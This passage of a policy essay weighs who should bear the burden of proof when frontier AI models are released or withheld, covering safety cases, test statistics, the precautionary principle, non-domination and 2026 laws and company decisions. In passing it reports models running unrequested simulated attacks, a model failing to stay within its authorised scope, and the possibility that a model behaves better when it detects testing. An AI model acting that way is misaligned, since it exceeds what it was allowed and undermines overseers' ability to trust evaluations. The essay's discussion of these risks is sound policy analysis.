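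This comparison depends on damage building up gradually enough for someone to stop it. If a single conversation could give an intruder everything he needs, hosting would help only if the developer's filters caught that conversation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies had to keep frontier weights closed and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and if sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts judged these measures as a package, so their answers do not show how much closed weights would contribute.

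### Which error can be reversed

A legislature that wrongly withholds the medical model can allow its release next year, but a developer that wrongly publishes the weights can't get them back. Nor can the developer fix the copies people already have, since nobody has to install a safer version and anyone can retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. Those copies may become more dangerous as people build better tools around them.

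Irreversibility can justify waiting even when release is already worthwhile. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that p is 0.2 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 3 per cent. The average is 0.76 per cent, which is below the threshold, so publishing the weights today has an expected net benefit of $240 million. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal which value is correct, and that the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit. The developer would then publish only if p turned out to be 0.2 per cent, in which case it would gain $900 million and impose an expected loss of $200 million. Since there is an 80 per cent chance of this:

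0.8 × ($900 million − $200 million) = $560 million

Waiting is worth more than twice as much as publishing now. A developer that hosts the model has less reason to wait, because it can learn from actual use and withdraw the model if p appears to be 3 per cent.

The calculation holds only if the year of testing is informative. If the legislature waits for a trial with a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, it may learn very little. Waiting also does irreversible harm, because some patients will die in the meantime. And if another developer publishes equally capable weights, withholding the medical model's weights prevents little harm, because p should count only the disasters that this release adds. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to place the burden on developers when their open weights would be the first of their kind, but a much weaker reason when the weights only match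 what people can already download.

### Who holds the information and who can pay for it

Before release, the developer knows most about either kind of model. If whoever wants to restrict a model bears the burden of justification, the developer may be better off not looking for dangers, since anything it finds could help justify a restriction. Sachs defends placing the burden on firms partly because it gives them a reason to research the risks of their products. But a developer that bears the burden may run only tests it expects to pass, so someone else should choose at least some of the tests.

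Hosting a model and publishing its weights differ more after release than before. The developer of a hosted model is the only one who can see how people use it and can keep collecting evidence, so its burden could reasonably continue for as long as the service runs. A developer that publishes weights sees little of what people do with them, but outsiders can examine the model. A hospital that finds a flaw, for example, can study it without the developer's permission. The information ground therefore supports a burden on the developer for either kind of release, but less strongly for open weights once they are public.

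Proof can be expensive. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A company that sells access to a frontier model can pay for that, but a university that releases a model's weights for free might not be able to, and neither could most of the people who would object to the release. If the law puts the burden of proof on the poorer side, that side may lose because it can't pay for the trial.

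The party that pays for the evidence need not be the one that bears the burden of proof. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the laboratory trial but had no authority over its design. A legislature could similarly charge large developers for independent tests and itself pay for tests of models from universities. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought AI developers and governments were the most responsible for addressing the risks, and users and the public were the most exposed to them. That is a reason not to make the public pay for the evidence, but it does not settle how developers and governments should divide the cost.

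### Safety cases and clean test records

A developer that bears the burden needs a way to meet it, and one option is a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case for hosting the medical model might work like this:

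1. The main claim is that the service will not give a moderately skilled intruder more than a stated amount of help.
2. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, for example that the model refuses most requests for attack code, that monitoring catches most of the rest, and that the developer can cut off a user within minutes.
3. It supports each claim with evidence, such as test results or records of past responses.
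4. It lists its assumptions, such as that nobody will steal the weights.
5. An independent reviewer looks for a false assumption, a gap between the evidence and a claim, or an attack that the case left out.

A safety case for open weights could not use most of these claims, because users can remove the refusals and the developer cannot monitor how they use the model. The developer would have to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after a skilled person has tried to bring it out. The laboratory trial is more relevant to that argument than to a safety case for a hosted service, because the models' safety filters were off. But it tested novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

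The main danger of safety cases is that the people writing them look for evidence to support their own conclusions. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that those who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. So the reviewer needs enough time, access and independence to reject the case.

Developers may want to rely on a long run of tests without a failure. If a system fails with probability f in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, because a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. When n is large, that value is approximately:

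f = 3/n

By the rule of three, if the medical model refuses all of 1,000 independently chosen requests for attack code, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. That may still be too high, because an intruder who made 1,000 attempts at a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need 3 million tests without a failure.

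The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 requests consist of 100 questions, each worded in 10 ways, and the model treats every wording alike, the developer effectively has only 100 trials and the bound is 3 per cent. Real failures often do depend on wording, so tests can miss them. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that even automated tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. They cite a study of YouTube in which searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first phrase would have missed the unscientific videos.

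Attackers do not choose their requests at random. They search for wording that works, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it. A model that can distinguish a test from real use might also behave better during the test. Retraining open weights in effect creates a different system, so the developer's clean record no longer applies. The rule of three is therefore useful for ordinary mistakes by a hosted model whose users resemble the testers, but it is of little use for deliberate attacks and almost none for modified copies.

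A legislature cannot establish the probability that a release will cause a disaster from the record of past releases. To show that the probability is at most 1 per cent, it would need about 300 independent releases of similarly capable models without a disaster, and by then it would be deciding whether to restrict a newer model.

### The precautionary principle

Many people would respond to this uncertainty with the precautionary principle. Scholars, scientists and activists agreed on a well-known version, the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity" rather than the public.

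The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* distinguishes weak versions of the precautionary principle, which cover only serious or irreversible damage, from strong versions, which lack that limit and reverse the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement is a strong version because it applies to any threat of harm and reverses the burden. Early tests of the medical model already suggest such a threat, so the developer would have to prove that release is safe. The statement does not specify how strong that proof must be.

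Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids them all. It forbids releasing the medical model because that might help intruders, but it also forbids withholding the model because patients might die of diseases it could have helped to treat. It forbids staged access for both reasons, since some patients would have to wait and some hospitals would be exposed.

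Defenders can reply that the Wingspread wording puts the burden on the proponent of an *activity*, and that releasing a model is an activity while leaving it unreleased is not. This reply avoids the paralysis, but it relies entirely on the distinction between acting and not acting. People also propose and carry out licensing statutes, and these may also threaten health. Defenders have to explain why such a statute isn't an activity, much as de Jasay had to explain why his logic did not protect the legislature's own acts.

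The statement itself contains a better reply, since it requires examining the full range of alternatives, including no action, through an open process that includes the people who may be affected. A legislature that does this will compare the risks of releasing the model with those of withholding it. That is close to comparing p × H with B, so the principle adds only a rule for cases the comparison leaves open.

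Sunstein's objection doesn't provide such a rule. He is right that both sides of the inequality contain possible harms, and a legislature that ignores the patients has made a mistake. But even a legislature that counts every harm on both sides has to choose a default if the evidence supports only a range of 0.2 to 3 per cent. A limited precautionary principle could help. It would apply only where there is specific evidence that a release could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm, and where further tests would probably narrow the range. That would often cover the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability, but seldom a hosted model.

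### Openness by default or a presumption of non-compliance

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for the permissive default, under which powerful open models are allowed unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Its argument is roughly that risk depends on how confident we are in an estimate as well as on probability and harm, that forecasts of catastrophe from AI are speculative, and that restrictions are sure to have drawbacks, including dependence on a few firms. It concludes that evidence for a restriction should meet a minimum threshold of confidence. The article compares AI with speech, groceries and electricity, which we would not restrict without specific and compelling evidence of harm.

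The comparison with groceries and electricity is weak, because food additives and electrical wiring must meet safety standards before anyone has shown that a particular product is harmful. The evidence threshold is a more serious idea, since it would stop legislatures from restricting models based on guesses. But if anyone seeking a restriction had to show with 95 per cent confidence that open weights would double a novice's chances of success, a trial like Hong and colleagues' would probably miss a real doubling. The weights would then be released, and they would remain available even if a larger trial later detected the effect. AI Frontiers concedes that it may be impossible to withdraw open models whose dangers emerge after release.

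El-Mhamdi and colleagues called for the opposite default, in which regulators would presume that large AI models break the law, even without evidence of a violation, until their developers obtain certification from an independent agency. They compared this with the rules for aircraft and drugs. They argued that civil society often lacks the money, time, expertise or data to prove that a model is non-compliant. Their examples concerned data protection and discrimination law. They surveyed mathematical results suggesting that a highly accurate model trained on data from many different users cannot be strongly protected against privacy leaks and planted data.

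Those results make it harder to defend their proposal as a burden developers could meet. If no accurate model can be secure, requiring strong security for certification amounts to a ban, like Attac's demand for proof of a total absence of risk. This may not trouble El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who also call for a moratorium on deploying such models at scale. But a legislature that wants developers to have a realistic chance of approval would need to state how much leakage or bias it will tolerate.

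Since 2022, outsiders have become better at producing evidence, as the studies by Hong and Zhang and their colleagues show. According to AI Frontiers, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart could receive test results. This weakens the argument from civil society's helplessness, though it still has some force because a large enough trial is expensive. Open models have also multiplied. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. No agency could certify each of them, so a presumption of non-compliance would have to apply mainly to the original weights.

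The evidence has also changed since AI Frontiers published its article, which maintained that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The laboratory trial, which had ended nine days before publication, partly supports that claim for mid-2025 models, but Zhang and colleagues' results and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues make it harder to defend for newer ones. The claim looks even weaker for computer intrusion since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The models responsible were not open, but AI Frontiers wants open models to match the closed frontier, so its argument has to cover open weights with similar abilities.

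The two proposals partly overlap. AI Frontiers accepts that the law could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings and document their decision. This gives the developer what *Schaffer* calls the burden of production and leaves the burden of persuasion with the restricter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would put both burdens on the developer. A developer that refused to test its weights would lose under either proposal. The outcomes would differ for a developer that tested thoroughly but still could not show that p was below 1 per cent.

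AI Frontiers' division of the burden seems right for a hosted model, because the developer can keep gathering evidence after release and act on it. If an open-weight model has a new and dangerous ability, the developer should also bear the burden of persuasion. It would need to test versions that experts had modified to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities, because intruders would use those versions.

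## Restrictions that developers impose themselves

A developer can keep a model from the public even when no law requires it. Suppose the company that built the medical model shelves it, or sells it to some hospitals but not others. A government that ordered this would have to justify the order. But no law has coerced anyone here, so the presumption of liberty seems to protect the company's refusal just as it would have protected a release.

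A developer that owns a model may decline to sell it. A hospital, for example, has no right to the developer's weights, so the developer breaches no duty by refusing. It owes nobody an explanation, just as a novelist owes none for burning a manuscript.

This assumes that the person refused can do without the thing or get it elsewhere. Under English common law, an innkeeper had to take in any traveller who could pay, unless he had a reasonable ground for refusing, because a traveller turned away at night might find no other bed. So whether an owner may refuse without giving a reason depends partly on how much the other person relies on him.

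### Freedom as non-domination

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) builds his republican conception of freedom around this kind of dependence. He starts with Thomas Hobbes, who thought that an obstacle makes you unfree only if it stops you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin required every option to be an open door, including those you don't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut a door whenever he likes, because you would then get through only with his permission.

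Freedom in this sense is non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. Roman republicans thought that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave, and Pettit compares the slave's position with that of a worker whose employer may fire her at will. Domination comes in degrees, depending partly on how easily the powerful party could interfere and how little it would lose by doing so. According to Pettit, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

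Critics since William Paley in the eighteenth century have replied that this is only a roundabout way of asking how likely interference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* answers with the example of a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods. The master interferes with him less and less, but it would be strange to say that the slave is becoming freer. Similarly, a start-up might keep its access to a model by never criticising the provider and avoiding products that the provider might want to sell. On Pettit's account, its caution is evidence of domination, even if the provider never cuts anyone off.

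Power dominates people only if it is uncontrolled, and republican theorists disagree about what counts as control. On a procedural view, effective rules that everyone concerned knows about are enough. On a democratic view, the people subject to the power must share in controlling it. A developer could satisfy the procedural view by binding itself to published rules, provided it could not drop them when they became inconvenient.

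### When a technology is indispensable

If people come to need frontier models for work, study and medical care, and only a few firms supply them, those firms could exclude people at will. Pettit holds that the state must protect citizens from domination by companies as well as by individuals, so it would have to limit this power even if the firms behaved well. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar argument about algorithms in general. It argues that technology companies can interfere with what people do and think, that the people affected have no comparable power over the companies, and that rapid innovation makes it harder for states to give them such power.

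The argument depends heavily on the word "indispensable". Pettit does not think that everyone must have equal access to everything. People who can't afford a private plane are still free so long as they can travel. The liberties that need protection are those people require to function in their own society, and these change with its technology. For someone drafting letters, the newest model is more like the private plane, because last year's model would be enough. But the newest model may be indispensable to a hospital whose attackers have it.

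It is also unclear when a refusal counts as interference. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor, 2013) quotes an earlier definition of Pettit's, in which to interfere is to try, more or less intentionally, "to worsen an agent's situation of choice", and context determines what counts as worse. A developer that keeps a new model entirely to itself leaves nobody with fewer options than before, but one that cuts off a company that has built a product on its model does reduce that company's options. The power to withdraw a model is therefore easier to describe as domination than the power not to release it.

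Selective access falls somewhere between the two. If a developer sells the medical model to only one of two rival hospitals, the other may be worse off than if neither had it. A developer that withholds a model from everyone can avoid this complaint, but it also gives up the chance to let defenders find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model.

### Renting from a few companies

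AI Frontiers cites the worry about dependence to argue for open models at the frontier. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model, GPT-OSS, two days before its stronger GPT-5. Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth. AI Frontiers saw a consensus forming that companies should open models behind the frontier but keep frontier models closed. It called the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent an essential tool from a handful of firms.

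A hospital that rents access to a model cannot inspect it for hidden faults, and the provider can raise the price or change the model overnight. Open weights remove what Pettit calls the doorkeeper, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the provider's goodwill. A contract can protect the hospital almost as well, but the hospital might have to go to court to enforce it.

Open weights give everyone this independence, including intruders. The hospital still depends on somebody else for the next model. Nobody can take away the copy it has, but that copy becomes less valuable each year if newer models keep getting better. AI Frontiers concedes that frontier models may cost so much that only a few rich firms can build them, and that those firms may publish them only for a time or under restrictive licences.

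### Whether competition is enough

Taylor thinks that competition can provide much of the protection that republicans expect from law. His example of extreme market power is Anaconda Copper, which dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana. Workers with no other employer to turn to are exposed to a manager's whims. When many firms compete for workers, a worker can leave, so those whims matter much less. Taylor concludes that republicans should value competitive markets for the same reason they value the rule of law. He does not think such markets stay competitive on their own, and wants the state to act against monopolies and cartels.

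Because several firms are at the frontier, a researcher whom one developer refuses can apply to another. This protects her well against a developer that merely dislikes her, but not if all of them refuse people like her. Taylor describes hospitals that agree on nurses' pay, so that a nurse gains little by moving. If frontier developers all reserved their strongest cyber functions for the same kinds of customer, the researcher would be in a similar position, even if their motive was safety rather than profit. The first developer to reach a new capability also has no competitors offering it until another developer catches up.

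Open models limit this power, but they were behind in late September 2026. Artificial Analysis (September 2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, gave that closed model 58 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, September 2026) reports that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The gap of about 12 points does not translate directly into months, and it may be larger or smaller for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. The open model would probably be adequate for many hospitals, which weakens any developer's power over them. A short lag also weakens the case for withholding, because hospitals have less time to repair their systems before others can obtain the same capability.

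### A duty to release

A legislature worried about domination might require developers to sell every model they build to anyone who can pay. A developer that thought its model was too dangerous to sell would then have to prove it. If its evidence were as inconclusive as the laboratory trial's, the developer would lose and have to sell a model that its own staff believed could get people killed. The duty might also lead developers to stop work on a promising model before it was finished enough to fall under the law.

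Pettit's theory does not require this. A judge can send people to prison, and we control that power with rules and appeals, not by making her acquit everyone. If a developer's power to refuse is dominating, the remedy is likewise to control how the developer uses it.

### Four decisions in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of its cybersecurity risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, grants that people see the decision as an attempt to be responsible, but objects that the public is relying on a few executives' discretion. Anthropic's reason, however, was the risk of harm to third parties, which most of those it excluded could recognise as a good reason. The choice of partners is harder to defend without published criteria. A small hospital that could have used the model to fix its own security flaws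 could fairly ask why it was excluded. Any justification would also have needed early review, since Anthropic published a system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June.

OpenAI's limits on Astra were narrower. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that OpenAI reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers after Astra became its first model to cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its published framework. Other customers could use Astra for other work. Outside evidence also supported the decision. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, against 6.3 per cent for an earlier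 OpenAI model. In December, OpenAI agreed to make Astra available to more developers and businesses, which it could do while keeping the strongest cyber functions restricted.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) explained that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The public has little to complain about, since no customer lost anything, no rival got the model first, and OpenAI gave up revenue. Outsiders could not check the internal tests, and a company might cite safety to hide a disappointing product. That would be dishonest, but it would give the company little power over anyone.

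In the Cursor case, OpenAI's motives were mixed and more open to doubt. SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor in August. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. There was specific evidence for this concern, since Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it and, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* recounts, Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. But OpenAI also had an obvious commercial interest in cutting off a competitor's product.

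OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Clubic complains that OpenAI explained neither the reversal nor how those protections would work. The protections may have solved the problem, or OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, as Clubic reports the news site TechCrunch speculating.

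OpenAI never withdrew the models that Cursor already had, so on Berlin's account Cursor's users lost little freedom. But for three months they had to plan around a decision they could not influence, in a dispute they had no part in, and Pettit's account explains what was wrong with that. The case was not severe, because users could choose other companies' models in Cursor or use OpenAI's models elsewhere, and SpaceX could protect its own interests.

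### Why a release needs reasons too

So far only refusals have needed justification, but a developer also exercises private power when it releases a model. If the medical model's weights would help intruders, the developer decides, at its own discretion, whether strangers gain a means of interfering with a hospital. The hospital has no say in this, just as Cursor's users had none in OpenAI's decision. *Final Authority in AI Governance* uses the phrase "authority without consequence" for providers that decide what AI may do in other organisations without bearing the results. The phrase applies to careless releases at least as well as to careless refusals.

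One might say that the hospital is protected by competition, as customers are. In fact, competition makes its position worse. Suppose seven developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing the weights. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 per cent

Competition among developers limits their power to withhold a model much better than their power to release one. A researcher who wants the weights needs only one willing developer, so having seven developers instead of one raises her chance of getting them from 10 to 52 per cent. It raises the hospital's chance of facing intruders who have the weights by the same amount. The researcher can stop dealing with a developer that treats her badly, but the hospital has no way to avoid a model that is already in circulation.

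Disposing of one's own property is different from exposing other people to danger. The view that developers, as owners, owe no reasons for either releasing or withholding a model is consistent, but it ignores this difference. A man may keep his dog at home without explaining himself, but his neighbours may fairly ask questions if he lets it loose. If either decision needs reasons by default, it is the release of a dangerous model. Refusing access needs reasons when people already rely on the model, when the developer favours some applicants over others, or when those refused have no adequate alternative.

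### Duties short of release

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three republican requirements for governments with discretionary power: they must give public reasons, let everyone contest decisions on equal terms, and provide forums for appeal. With some changes, these requirements could also apply to a developer whose refusals have serious effects.

Published criteria would tell applicants in advance what they have to show. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would sort systems into tiers for learning, exploration and full frontier use, according to their capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and safety record. Each system would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so calling a powerful agent "educational" would not make it easier to obtain. MAIAM prefers an independent body to set the tiers, with good reason. Semafor reported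 in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Whatever the merits of that change, rules do not reliably constrain a company that can rewrite them. A compulsory notice period before changes took effect would help somewhat.

*Equal treatment* means applying the same criteria to similar applicants, not giving everyone access. OpenAI could have defended its August decision this way if it would also have cut off a customer that had broken its contracts but wasn't a competitor. Criteria can be unfair even when a developer applies them consistently. If only organisations with a large security team qualify for early access, small hospitals will always fail, though they may need the help most. The developer could let several small hospitals apply through a shared security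 service.

*Appeal* lets a rejected applicant learn the reason and get a second decision from someone who did not make the first. It matters most for those who already rely on a model, and they should normally keep their access while the appeal is pending, unless waiting would be dangerous. The developer does not have to reveal how it detects misuse, since that would help intruders avoid detection. A service with millions of users could not hold a hearing for every blocked account, so it might limit full appeals to customers facing heavy losses.

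*Outside review* could check whether a safety reason is genuine. Hatheway points to METR, a nonprofit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. METR receives computing credits from laboratories it works with, while organisations without such relationships often cannot get full access. Reviewers who depend on a developer's goodwill may be tempted to behave like the cautious start-up. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes funded by governments and philanthropists. These institutes would also need a secure right to examine models, including those the developer has withheld.

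Even without the power to order a release, a reviewer could publish a finding that the developer's stated reason was inadequate, or require the developer to reconsider an applicant it had treated unfairly. It could also examine the case for releasing a model. A right to delay the release would be easier to defend, because the people at risk cannot opt out.

*Digital Domination* suggests that the market may encourage companies to give users more control, since customers often prefer it. That may work for settings and personal data, but it is less likely to help people whom a developer has refused, because they are not its customers. Still, imposing all these duties on every small developer would be expensive and would probably reduce the competition that protects users. A legislature could impose them only on developers whose refusal would leave people without an adequate substitute, and apply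 only ordinary anti-discrimination law to the rest.

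## Where laws and governments have put the burden

A government, unlike a company withholding its own model, needs legal authority to restrict one, and that authority usually determines who has to prove what if the developer objects. The burden varies widely. Under one American rule, a business challenging a law must refute every reason the legislature might have had for it, while under another, the government must prove that disaster is nearly certain before it can stop a newspaper from publishing.

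### What the US Constitution requires

The burden in an American court depends on how the court classifies the model. If the court treats releasing the medical model as ordinary business, the legislature has to justify very little. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone challenging an economic regulation must "negative every conceivable basis which might support it". This requires the business to refute an endless list of reasons, which de Jasay thought made no sense to ask of anyone. Courts also accept "rational speculation" from the legislature in place of evidence, so the developer would almost certainly lose.

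When the U.S. government tries to stop publication, by contrast, it bears the burden. After the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. United States* (1971) that the government had a heavy burden and had not met it. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A court would probably start from the 1971 test if the government tried to stop the computer scientist from publishing an attack that a frontier model had found.

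Courts apply a separate test to licensing schemes for expression. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that such a board must prove that the law may forbid the film, must quickly either license it or go to court, and must get a prompt decision from a judge. The Court relaxed these rules in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) for permits that do not depend on what people say, provided that adequate standards limit the officials who grant them. A board that refused AI models only for failing a published list of intrusion tests might therefore need only clear standards, while a board that refused them for the opinions in their output would have to meet the *Freedman* requirements and would probably lose in court.

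The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's weights count as constitutionally protected expression. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government once treated as a munition. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it also considered what code does when someone runs it. Under the test it applied, the government may regulate code if it has an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and can point to harms that are real rather than conjectural. If courts treated weights the same way, a legislature would need more evidence than the medical model's inconclusive early tests, but it would not have to prove that a disaster was certain.

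### Montana's right to compute

Montana law protects computing in general, whether or not it counts as expression. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a fundamental right to own and use technological tools from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Under the section *Right to compute* (2025), restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources "for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

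The word "demonstrably" puts the burden on the government, and the Montana Legislature's *Definitions* (2025) makes that burden heavy by treating an interest as compelling only if it is of the highest order and a less restrictive measure would not achieve it. It defines computational resources to include software, algorithms and machine learning as well as hardware. Restrictions include tests and permits, so a county that wanted to test the medical model before hospitals could run it would have to meet the same standard as one that wanted to ban it. The county should find the test easier to defend, since few measures are milder. But Nora, Tom and Miriam could all accept a testing duty even if no one had proved it necessary.

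The phrase "lawful purposes" is ambiguous. Suppose Montana made it a crime to run an unlicensed frontier model. If running one were then unlawful, the act would no longer protect it, and the state could escape its burden by passing the kind of law the burden is supposed to control. *Liberty, Presumption of* has the same weakness, because it lets any applicable rule rebut the presumption. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the user's *purpose* is unlawful for some independent reason. A hospital that runs the model to read scans has a lawful purpose with or without a licence, while someone who runs it to break into computer systems does not. That seems the better reading, since the other would leave the act with almost no effect.

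Even so, the act protects developers less than it appears to. It binds state and local government but not the federal government. A later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions, unless a court agrees that the state constitution contains the right. The act protects owning and using computational resources, which may not include releasing model weights. It also requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to adopt a reasonable risk management policy, although only after deploying the system.

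### Publication duties and market powers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the act with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as part of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks.

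The current RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). A developer that does this may release the medical model without persuading anyone that it is safe. To penalise a developer, the state must prove in court that the developer broke one of these duties. New York therefore makes developers produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion with the state.

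The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power once a model is on the market. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer may offer "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that it is an exception. The European Commission decides whether to accept them. If it rejects them, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, though the developer does not need permission to release the model.

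The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Where it is "necessary and appropriate", it may require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also require measures to reduce a risk, if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The act does not attach this evidential condition to the stronger power of recall, though the general EU principle of proportionality would demand strong reasons for a recall anyway. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge a measure in the EU courts, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

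China comes closest to pre-approval. Since 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard set out what they should show, including that the model refused at least 95 per cent of the test questions it was supposed to refuse. Developers can meet that burden, unlike Attac's demand for a total absence of risk. But the standard also covers political content, and Hayek feared such restrictions from officials who control the means of publishing.

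The table compares these rules. The last column shows what happens while a dispute is unresolved.

| Rule | Who must show what | Standard | Before whom | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, model as ordinary business | Developer: no conceivable reason supports the law | Almost impossible to meet | Court | The law applies |
| US, weights treated like source code | Government: an important purpose and a real harm | More than conjecture | Court | The law applies unless a judge suspends it |
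| US, order against publication | Government: direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Near certainty | Court | Publication may go ahead unless a judge stops it |
| Montana | State or local government: a compelling interest and no milder measure | "Demonstrably necessary" | Court | The restriction applies unless a judge suspends it |
| New York | State: the developer broke a duty to publish, follow or report | Ordinary civil proof | Court | The model stays available |
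| EU, systemic risk | Developer: its model is an exception | "Sufficiently substantiated" | Commission | The duties apply |
| EU, recall | Commission: a recall is necessary and appropriate | Proportionality | Commission, then EU courts | The recall stands unless a judge suspends it |
| China | Developer: the service passes official tests | Published pass rates | Regulator | No public launch |

### The export controls of June 2026

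The main American dispute of 2026 did not involve any of the special rules for AI. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model showed hacking abilities that alarmed officials. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with the government.

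Section 3(c) of the order added that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaimer limited only what officials could do under that section and did not affect any powers they had under other laws.

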